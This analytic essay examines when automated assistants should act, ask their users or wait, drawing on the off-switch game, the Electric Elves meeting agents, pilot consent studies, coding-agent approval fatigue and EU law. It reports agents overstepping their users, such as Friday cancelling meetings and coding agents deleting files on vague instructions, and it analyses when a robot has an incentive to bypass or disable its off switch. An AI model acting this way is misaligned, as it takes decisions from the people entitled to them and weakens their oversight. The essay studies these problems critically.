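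Two plans are consistent if the agent can rationally believe that both acts could take place. They are also consistent if it can rationally believe that the reasons for the two acts could not both apply, because then the plans never conflict.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson give the example of a pedestrian who wants to catch a bus. He starts to cross the street without noticing an oncoming car, and a bystander drags him back. Their plans are roughly these:

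- **The pedestrian:** if I want to catch a bus, the stop is across the street and no cars are approaching, I will cross.
- **The bystander:** if a car is approaching and he is about to cross, I will stop him.

A pedestrian can't cross the road while a bystander is holding him back, so the two acts can't both take place. But he plans to cross only if no car is approaching, and she plans to hold him back only if one is, so the two plans never apply at the same time. She therefore used force on him without violating his autonomy, because he never planned to walk in front of a car.

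Automatic braking seems to pass for the same reason. The driver plans to keep going as long as the road is clear, and the car brakes only when it isn't.

Whether dragging the pedestrian back violates his autonomy depends on his actual plan. If he had seen the car and decided to run for the bus anyway, his reasons and the bystander's could both apply, and dragging him back would violate his autonomy. But Kim, Hooker and Donaldson hold that blocking an unethical plan violates nobody's autonomy, so there would be no violation if his plan was unethical, perhaps because the driver might swerve and get hurt.

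Undecided people are harder to protect with this principle. The calendar's owner has no plan to accept or decline the invitation, so accepting it doesn't conflict with a plan to do either. The principle helps her only if she has a plan about the deciding itself, such as "if a friend invites me to dinner, I will think it over and answer him myself". She can't carry out that plan once the assistant has answered. Many people have plans like this for friends but not for routine team meetings, so the principle may give sensible results. But the assistant needs evidence of which plans the owner has. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson use the principle to determine what must be true for an act to be permissible, and data about people's beliefs and values to help determine whether it is true.

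They fit consent into the same scheme by treating consent to a risk of interference as a condition in the person's own plan. For example, the woman in the restaurant who told her friend to order for her if the waiter came early planned to choose her meal only if she was ready in time.

The principle is much less strict about risk. Suppose a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), an earlier version of the work, stipulates that failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which makes it inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans. Braking may cause a crash from behind, but any chance that it won't, however small, is enough to make braking consistent with the other driver's plans. So the driver in front must brake.

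That is surely the right answer, but the same leniency would help the coding agent. If there is any chance that the developer's colleague kept a copy of his test results, deleting the folder is consistent with his plan to use them. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson would have to rule out the deletion with another of their principles, which requires an act to do at least as much expected good as any available ethical alternative. The deletion would probably fail this test, because the agent could look for a copy first in a few seconds. Early acts that are merely risky therefore have to be judged largely by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks.

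### When acting is worth the risk

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) described how LookOut, a scheduling assistant he helped develop at Microsoft, decides whether to act, ask or wait. LookOut analyses the email its user has just opened and estimates the probability that she wants to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it does nothing, asks whether she would like an appointment, or opens her calendar and fills in a draft. The developers initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

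Let p be the probability that she wants the service. If she does want it, acting makes her better off than doing nothing by some amount B. If she doesn't, acting makes her worse off by some amount H. Acting has the higher expected value when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = H / (B + H).

The assistant should act when p is above p* and do nothing when it is below. Suppose a booking is worth 1 to the calendar's owner if she wants it and −3 if she doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 0. Then B is 1, H is 3 and p* is 3/4, so the assistant should book when it is more than 75% sure she wants the booking.

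Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Suppose a question is worth 0.8 if she wants the booking, because she gets it but has to answer first, and −0.1 if she doesn't, because the question interrupts her for nothing. The expected values are:

- **Act:** p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- **Ask:** 0.8p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.1
- **Do nothing:** 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 4p − 3 is greater than 0.9p − 0.1, which means p is above 2.9/3.1, or about 0.94. Between 0.11 and 0.94, the assistant should ask. An assistant that can ask therefore needs to be much surer before it acts than one that can't, because she can still get the booking if it asks first.

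If the owner can easily cancel an unwanted booking, the loss might fall from 3 to 0.5. Acting is then worth 1.5p − 0.5 and is better than asking when p is above about 0.67. The table gives the expected values for four probabilities.

| Probability that she wants it | Do nothing | Ask | Act, hard to undo | Act, easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.06 | −2.80 | −0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
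| 0.80 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

At a probability of 0.8, the assistant should ask before making a booking that is hard to undo but go ahead with one that is easy to undo.

These values change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers it. Questions are also more disruptive when the owner is busy. If this lowers the value of asking by 0.3, whether or not she wants the booking, the assistant should ask only when the probability that she wants it is between 0.44 and 0.84. It then stays silent more often, but it also books more often without asking, when she is least likely to notice. Many people would not want an assistant that takes more decisions away from them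 the busier they are, even though the arithmetic is correct.

LookOut was more cautious than this. When it acted, it filled in a draft that the user could edit before saving, so she still made the decision. If it couldn't work out an exact time, it showed her the relevant week and left the rest to her. When it asked a question and got no reply, it withdrew, whereas the calendar assistant with a veto window goes ahead. Users could set the values or the two thresholds themselves, so a cautious owner could forbid bookings below 99%.

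This depends on the probability being accurate. An assistant that estimates 0.95 will make the hard-to-undo booking. If the true probability is 0.85, the booking is worth 0.40 on average, while asking would have been worth 0.67.

A second difficulty is that doing nothing now doesn't rule out acting later. Tang and colleagues therefore count the chance to learn more and step in later as part of the value of silence. For example, it may be worth leaving an invitation for next month until Friday, because by then the owner may have answered it or mentioned that she will be away. They also point out that an assistant finds out when she rejects its help, but if it stays silent, it may never find out that she needed help.

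### The off-switch game

Horvitz's rule assigns a fixed value to asking. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) calculate the value of letting a person decide and show how it depends on her judgement. They studied whether a robot would have an incentive to disable its own off switch, but their model also fits an assistant that could answer an invitation before its owner does.

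The robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for a human, but it is uncertain of the value, U, that a particular act would have for her. The robot moves first. It can act at once without asking her. It can propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

| The robot's move | Value if she would allow the act | Value if she would stop it |
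|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes the act and waits | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the act is worth +10 and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

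Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a human always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Her choice gives the robot information about U, the act's value to her, and because waiting does no harm in this model, that information can't make the decision worse on average. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would carry no information, and waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

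People make mistakes, so suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. Acting at once is worth 2, so the robot should act first when e is above 0.4.

When gains and losses are equal, as here, the robot should bypass the human if she is more likely to choose wrongly than the act is to be bad. A robot that is 95% sure that an act is good should therefore bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. A very confident robot will defer to almost nobody, and an overconfident one will do the same without good reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also drops the assumption that the robot can always trust the human to be rational.

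Delay can also make waiting the worse choice. On these numbers, if the delay loses 4 or more, waiting gains nothing even when the person judges perfectly. If she errs a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 4 before subtracting the loss from delay, and a loss of more than 2 makes waiting worse. Emergency braking is an extreme case because there is no time to ask the driver.

A constant error rate is unrealistic, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the human allows the act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 5, she makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the act is worth +10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. With the same 0.6 and 0.4 probabilities, waiting is worth 4.8 and acting 2 in the important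 case, while in the trivial case waiting is worth 0.15 and acting 0.2. The robot should therefore consult her about important matters and settle small ones by itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car as an example of a human who shouldn't have an off switch. It is quite clear what the car should do, and the toddler would be very bad at judging whether something had gone wrong, so it would be irresponsible to show the child the switch.

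Designers could make a robot easier to stop by making it less confident, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick out good acts to propose. This reduced its usefulness more when it had more acts to choose from.

They also acknowledge that the robot in the game can learn about U only from the human's choice. With other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. The calendar assistant has many such sources, including years of the owner's email, so it probably has less reason to wait for her than the game implies.

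### The Electric Elves

The game ends after one move and assumes that the human will respond, but in practice she may be driving or asleep. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports on the use of Electric Elves, a system that managed meetings for members of a research group at the University of Southern California. It gave each member a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings when its user was late, order lunch and volunteer the user to give a presentation. Friday contacted users through their workstations or through handheld devices, some of which also tracked their location.

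At first, Friday learned rules from its user's past choices. One set predicted what she would decide, and another predicted whether she would want Friday to decide without her. When the rules called for asking her, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. This left other people sitting in meetings while Friday waited to find out whether she was coming.

The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided by itself. This worked better for a while, but when Friday was running day and night it made some memorable mistakes:

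- It cancelled Tambe's meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
- Another Friday, Pynadath's, cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

When the time limit expired, Friday treated a user's silence as permission to act, whether or not it was able to decide well. The 50 postponements were a different kind of failure. Friday applied its rule correctly each time, but the rule left out the annoyance to everyone else.

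Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if she doesn't reply, give her more time, and decide by itself only if she still hasn't replied. To compare strategies, Friday estimates how good the user's decision and its own would be, how soon she is likely to reply, how much the delay would harm the rest of the group, and how much disruption a postponement would cause.

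Friday should take a decision back when the expected loss from further waiting is greater than the gain from having the user decide. Suppose the user's decision would be worth 6 points more than Friday's, and the group loses 1 point for each minute of waiting. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, so the group would lose 5 points and Friday should wait. On a handheld device they took about an hour, so the group would lose 60 points and Friday should decide at once.

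The five-minute limit would be wrong in both cases. If a user at the workstation is equally likely to reply in any given minute, then after five minutes without an answer, Friday can still expect to wait another five, just as it could at the start. Scerri and colleagues show that in this situation, if the harm from delay doesn't grow faster over time, an assistant that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the user indefinitely. For meetings, the harm does grow faster, because more and more people are sitting in a room waiting, so most good strategies end with Friday deciding.

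Postponing a meeting gives the user more time to answer. This is most useful when her chance of replying is moderate, because the extra time is wasted if she is very unlikely to reply and unnecessary if she is about to. Each postponement also irritates people more than the last, so an assistant that plans ahead will choose one long delay over many short ones.

The group used the new method for several months, and it made thousands of decisions about who should decide. Scerri and colleagues say these decisions were consistently sensible. They built the system and were among its users, so their assessment is weaker evidence than the list of failures, which they had no reason to exaggerate.

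Current assistants face the same problem, but they can do far more. Mirsky and colleagues recommend models like these for software agents built on language models, and add that the models must now account for tools with uncertain effects and for actions that may already be under way when the user answers.

### Whether the person is more than a source of information

In all these calculations, the machine waits for a person because her answer is likely to improve the result. If it could predict her answer well enough, it would have no reason to wait. But people's right to answer their own invitations doesn't depend only on how well they judge what they would enjoy. A man who could predict his neighbour's vote with 99% accuracy would still wrong her by casting her ballot for her.

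The objection applies directly to the off-switch game, in which an act has the same value, U, whether the robot acts at once or waits for the human's approval, so approval adds no value of its own. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* gives the premises behind this approach: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Under these premises, a robot that has already observed enough behaviour would learn little by asking.

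The game also uses how often people make mistakes to justify bypassing them, which is the wrong reason. On the earlier numbers, the robot should act first when the human errs more than 40% of the time. An owner who regrets half the dinners she accepts is above that limit, but she still has the right to accept them. The toddler makes more mistakes than she does, but he also has no authority over whether he goes to preschool. The game doesn't represent authority, so it treats an impulsive adult and a small child as the same kind of case.

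One could reply that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were studying when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone, not who is entitled to decide. This matters even if the human has a right to the switch, because a robot with no incentive to respect that right might find a way around it. They also point out that the human may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't, so even a robot that knew her preferences perfectly could benefit from waiting. These are good defences of the game as a study of incentives, but a designer who uses it to determine when an assistant may bypass its owner still has to answer the objection about who is entitled to decide.

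Another reply is to count the loss of the decision as a harm in the calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible extension of their game. In the booking example, suppose that taking the decision away from the owner lowers the value of acting by k. If she certainly wants the booking, acting is worth 1 − k and asking is worth 0.8. So if k is above 0.2, asking is better than acting at every probability, even if the booking is easy to undo. The assistant should therefore never book without asking when it can reach her and she minds losing the decision more than being interrupted. When it can't reach her, it may still act if the expected benefit is large enough, which seems about right for the last place at a hearing she has wanted to attend for months.

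A large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed penalty, so it would justify answering for her even when she is sitting next to the phone and the assistant could easily ask. It is also unclear where the penalty k should come from. If k measures how much she dislikes being bypassed, it falls to zero when she never finds out, although acting behind her back seems worse than acting openly. Letting her set k herself, as LookOut's users could set theirs, partly answers this objection because she then controls when the assistant may decide.

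Tang and colleagues argue instead that authorisation must be a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. Their design records which acts, objects and purposes the user has authorised and when each permission expires. The assistant compares the value of only those acts that the record permits and that don't carry too great a risk of severe harm. If it is unclear whether an act is authorised, the assistant may ask but may not act. Only a verified grant or withdrawal of permission can change the record. Accepting nine suggestions in a row therefore doesn't authorise the tenth, however confident the assistant is.

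This also makes asking valuable even without uncertainty. Tang and colleagues note that a question has no value as information if the answer wouldn't change the assistant's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of what it does next. When the assistant is certain that the owner will say yes, it learns nothing about her wishes from her answer, but it gets her permission. The same answer would have no value in the off-switch game.

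A strict constraint causes problems in emergencies, when there is no time to ask. A driver can authorise her car in advance to brake for obstacles, but people can't foresee every emergency, and a broad permission to act "when necessary" brings back most of the original problem. The designer has to choose between an assistant that sometimes misses the last place at the hearing and one that sometimes makes decisions it had no right to make. The first assistant is plainly better for handling a dinner invitation.

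Constraints can also come from the user. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid or require particular actions by Friday, after finding that people wanted to be sure certain decisions would always come to them. Mirsky and colleagues similarly hold that an agent shouldn't treat gaining more autonomy as a substitute for respecting the limits its user has chosen. A rule that Friday must never cancel a meeting by itself would have prevented two of the mistakes on the list, and a rule against volunteering anyone would have prevented a third. Neither rule would have stopped the 50 postponements, because a user who allowed Friday to delay a meeting by five minutes would have permitted each one. Friday could have avoided them only by working out how much disruption they would cause in total.

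## Approval, veto and review: where the human stands in the loop

Reserving a decision for a person doesn't guarantee that they will make it well or in time. A designer can require the person's approval before the machine acts (level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation), give them a limited time to stop the act (level 6), or send them a report afterwards (levels 7 to 9).

| | Approval before the act | Veto window | Report after the act |
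|---|---|---|---|
| **What she must notice** | That this request is unlike the routine ones | That the time is running | That a report has come and something in it matters |
| **What she must understand** | What the act will do | What the act will do, before the time runs out | What the machine did and what she can still repair |
| **What she must do** | Refuse when she should | Stop the machine in time | Repair the damage, warn others, change the permission |
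| **What happens if she does nothing** | The machine waits | The machine acts | The act stands |
| **How it usually fails** | She approves without checking | The time runs out | She reads it too late |

Of approval, veto and review, only approval prevents the machine from acting before a person chooses, because it must wait for her answer. But if she approves whatever appears on her screen, she decides very little.

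### Pilots who consented too easily

Under what aviation researchers call *management by consent*, the automation acts only after the pilot approves. Under *management by exception*, it may start an action without approval, and the pilot has to intervene if she objects. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies* and found a strong preference for consent, mostly because it left the pilots in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was unimportant.

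Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while air traffic control sent them clearances, such as instructions about altitude and route. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead.

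Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish *goal conflicts*, where something is wrong with the instruction, from *implementation conflicts*, where something is wrong with how the automation carries it out. A clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft is a goal conflict. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way. Pilots were worse at detecting implementation conflicts than goal conflicts, and most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

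Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes automation that does more than the pilot asked. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion, since they check what they expect to change. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

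Making approval easier can also make it less informed. Olson describes a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to respond, and some tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot.

A person may fail to examine a request because she trusts whoever it came from, even if she is wary of the machine that will carry it out. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots missed more conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation.

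These were trained professionals with good reason to care about the answer. A user approving her calendar assistant's reply on her phone between two other tasks would probably do no better.

### Approval fatigue and coding agents

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from approving one request after another. Coding agents can easily cause it because a single repair may involve dozens of commands. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

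A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether developers notice the harmful ones, somebody has to know which ones are harmful.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as expected from approval fatigue.

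The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic was also defending a product decision with its own data. But a developer would have to be several times as careful as these testers for approval to catch even half of the dangerous commands. In 62% of cases, real users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

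Anthropic's *auto mode* replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. The company made it the default on several of its paid plans in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without this check. Almost everything else goes to a *classifier*, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action before it happens. The classifier sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check and reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return.

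In the experiment, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Auto mode also has to judge consent, which is harder than spotting danger. Under Anthropic's rule, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. But in Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's stored history.

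Anthropic grants that auto mode may be a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. Auto mode compares better with the approval people actually give, because its classifier is a better filter than a tired approver. But the classifier's approval is not her decision. When it wrongly lets a deletion through, the agent acts without asking her and before she has chosen.

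People do push back when they are asked a better question. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Some of these rejections must reflect a wish for a different plan rather than a discovered danger, since asking for another takes little effort. Still, the developer sees a plan once, in ordinary language, while she is thinking about what she wants, but it can't show her every step that follows. In Olson and Sarter's terms, approving a plan is a good way to catch goal conflicts but a poor way to catch implementation conflicts, which the pilots missed most.

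### Suggestions that feel like one's own

An anonymous draft, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, proposes a different reason why approval fails. If an assistant has learned a person's preferences well enough, its suggestions fit her intentions so well that they feel like her own thoughts. People usually start to scrutinise an act when it conflicts with their values or wishes. A suggestion that feels familiar doesn't seem to conflict with them, so she approves it with less scrutiny than she would give a stranger's.

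The draft's example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. It buys and sells much as she would, and she overrides nothing. Under competitive pressure, it begins to exploit thinly traded securities at the expense of less-informed traders. She may be able to see the trades, but they look to her like her own strategy working.

This differs from *moral disengagement*, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people excuse a harm they have at least partly recognised. The investor makes no excuses because it hasn't occurred to her that there is anything to excuse. If the draft is right, showing her more information would help less than the designers hope.

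The theory makes testable predictions, including that users will be slow to override a personalised agent when it drifts into harmful behaviour, but nobody has tested them yet. The tapping experiments make the idea somewhat plausible, since people claimed a device's taps as their own when the taps were close to what they were about to do. But a tap has no moral content, and feeling that one made it is quite different from endorsing a trade.

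The theory also isn't needed to explain the failures described so far. Developers approve shell commands even though the commands hardly feel like their own thoughts. The draft itself cites experiments in which people became more willing to cheat when they could give a machine a general goal. Researchers usually explain such results by the distance that delegation creates, which is nearly the opposite of feeling that the machine's acts are one's own.

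It may also be reasonable to scrutinise a familiar suggestion less. If an assistant has been right about the owner's dinners for a year, its next suggestion is probably right too. But a match with her wishes is evidence only about her wishes, not about facts she doesn't know or people those wishes leave out, such as the traders on the other side of the deal. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people the same harmful suggestion from a personalised assistant and from an equally accurate generic one. If people approved it more often from the personalised assistant, the feeling of ownership would explain part of the reduced scrutiny.

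### When a veto is nominal

A veto is *nominal* when a person has the right to stop an act but little chance of doing so. Suppose a developer checks her screen every 30 seconds, and a coding agent announces each deletion 10 seconds before it happens. If the announcement is equally likely to come at any moment between two checks, she has a one in three chance of seeing it before the files are deleted.

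She also needs time to read the announcement, realise that the folder matters and press stop. If that takes 4 seconds, she has to look during the first 6 seconds of the window, and her chance falls to 6/30, or one in five. With a window of W seconds, an interval of T seconds between checks, and r seconds to understand and act, the chance of a usable veto is

(W − r) / T,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. To be sure of a chance to stop every deletion, she needs a window of at least T + r, which here is 34 seconds.

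Few people check anything at regular intervals. Suppose a person checks at random moments, on average T = 30 seconds apart, and needs r seconds to respond. If the veto window lasts W seconds and W is longer than r, her chance of looking early enough to veto the action is 1 − e^(−(W − r)/T), which rises as the window gets longer but never reaches certainty.

| Length of the window | Regular checks every 30 seconds | Random checks, 30 seconds apart on average |
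|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20% | 18% |
| 20 seconds | 53% | 41% |
| 34 seconds | 100% | 63% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 85% |

These are the chances that she can respond in time, and she may still respond incorrectly. If she recognises only half of the bad deletions she sees, a 10-second window lets her stop about one in ten.

Four seconds is also optimistic for anything complicated. Before the crash near Cali, the pilots entered the wrong navigation point, and the flight computer turned the aircraft in almost the opposite direction. According to Olson, they took nearly a minute to realise it. With r at 60 seconds and checks every 30 seconds, a window would have to last 90 seconds.

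A long window can also leave a person no real chance to object. The calendar assistant sends its note at noon and gives its owner until five, but if she reads her messages only at nine each morning, she will never see one in time. The formula doesn't apply to her because it assumes that notes arrive at a random point between checks. An alert on her phone would help if alerts were rare enough for her to look at them. If the developer runs several agents that together announce 20 actions a minute, and she spends 4 seconds on each, she would need 80 seconds every minute.

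People who supervise automation are also slower than those who do the task themselves. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews research on the *out-of-the-loop* problem, in which supervisors struggle to detect failures, understand what the system is doing and decide what to do next. In one study it cites, drivers took significantly longer to brake in an emergency when they had been using cruise control. In another, drivers held the wheel and watched the road after reminders from the car, but still failed to stop it from hitting an object. The pilots' preference for management by exception under heavy workload is therefore rather worrying, because it replaces approval with a veto when they have the least attention to spare for using it.

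Finally, the veto has to work. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots knew something was wrong and tried to continue the landing, but at that time they could not override the A300's autopilot by pushing against the controls. They didn't work out that they had to disengage it. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

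### Why a car should not wait for approval

Emergency braking is the clearest case against requiring approval. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h, or about 13.9 metres per second, detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. On a dry road it can slow by about 8 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/2a = 13.9²/16, or about 12 metres, to stop. If it brakes at once, it stops about 3 metres short of the pedestrian.

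A car travelling at 50 km/h is 15 metres from a pedestrian and needs about 12 metres to stop. If it asks the driver before braking and she takes one second to approve, which would be quick, it travels 13.9 metres in that time. It then has 1.1 metres left in which to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h. A veto window causes the same problem if the car waits for the window to close before braking, because the car has only 3 metres to spare and covers them in about a fifth of a second.

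A driver can learn what an automatic emergency braking system does before she drives, and she may be able to interrupt the braking once it has begun. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, requires a way to interrupt it, such as pressing the accelerator hard. This helps if the car brakes for a shadow and keeps braking, but it won't prevent a jolt that is over before she understands it. People mostly oversee emergency braking earlier, when engineers choose the conditions that trigger it and regulators test the result.

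The coding agent was under no such time pressure, since the build could have stayed broken until the developer came back from lunch.

### What a report can still achieve

A report can't give a person back a choice that a machine has already made for her, but if the result is reversible, she may still be able to decide the outcome. For example, a developer who learns from a report that a machine has deleted files can restore them while they are still in the recycle bin, but if she reads the report a week later, it may be too late.

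A report is still useful when the files can't be recovered. It can prevent the agent from doing the same thing to the next folder. The colleague can repeat his tests while he still has the equipment and warn anyone relying on the results. The developer can explain to him what happened and change the agent's permissions. The report is also evidence if they disagree about compensation.

Review depends on what the report contains. A report of "Build repaired" may be true and still omit the one thing the reviewer needed to know. Olson complains that cockpit automation gives pilots plenty of feedback about what it is doing but little about why, and a list of 400 commands has the same fault. A useful report lists the irreversible acts first, with the instruction or rule that led to each and anything the reviewer can still do about it.

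The person reviewing a machine's actions may not be the one who gave the instruction. On long flights, relief crews take over an aircraft that is following inputs other pilots entered hours before. Olson notes that long delays between an input and its effect make errors harder to detect, because people forget what they expected. A developer who reads in the morning what an agent did overnight is in a similar position, even if she set the task herself.

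Reports pile up, too, and people skim them for the same reason that they click through prompts.

### Oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

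Article 14 doesn't generally specify when a person must intervene, so a design may combine approval, veto and review in proportion to the risk. It does require approval when a remote biometric system identifies somebody, for example from a camera image. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Two people who each approve 97% of what they see would satisfy the wording but add little protection, unless their training and working conditions let them check properly.

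These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set an August 2026 date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. An ordinary calendar assistant or coding agent is in neither group.

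Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects the person whom a decision is about. It gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Software that stops a benefit payment before any caseworker has looked at the file would normally fall under it. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In the cases of contract and consent, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. The law therefore expects a person to take part before the decision, but under these exceptions it accepts one who comes in afterwards. (This is the text adopted in 2016. The European Commission proposed rewording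 the article in November 2025.)

An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by employing somebody to press "confirm". European data protection authorities reject this in their guidelines, which require the human involvement to be more than a token gesture and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend, even if a person at the lender gives the final approval.

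### Who starts the manoeuvre

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law. *UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2024) has been in force since 22 September 2024 and covers *driver control assistance systems*, which help a driver to steer and control speed continuously. Its introduction states that drivers always remain responsible for controlling the vehicle and must permanently monitor both their surroundings and the system.

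The rules distinguish three ways a manoeuvre such as a lane change can begin. In a *driver-initiated* manoeuvre, the driver gives the command and the car carries it out. In a *driver-confirmed* one, the car proposes the lane change and waits for the driver to agree, an arrangement called management by consent. In a *system-initiated* one, the car starts by itself and the driver has to intervene if they object.

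Regulators have taken some time to accept system-initiated manoeuvres. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records an earlier proposal to make room for rules about them and a supplement, adopted by 41 votes to none, that removed references to them. The removal was meant to prevent misreading of the regulation, because the responsible task force had not yet proposed how to approve these manoeuvres.

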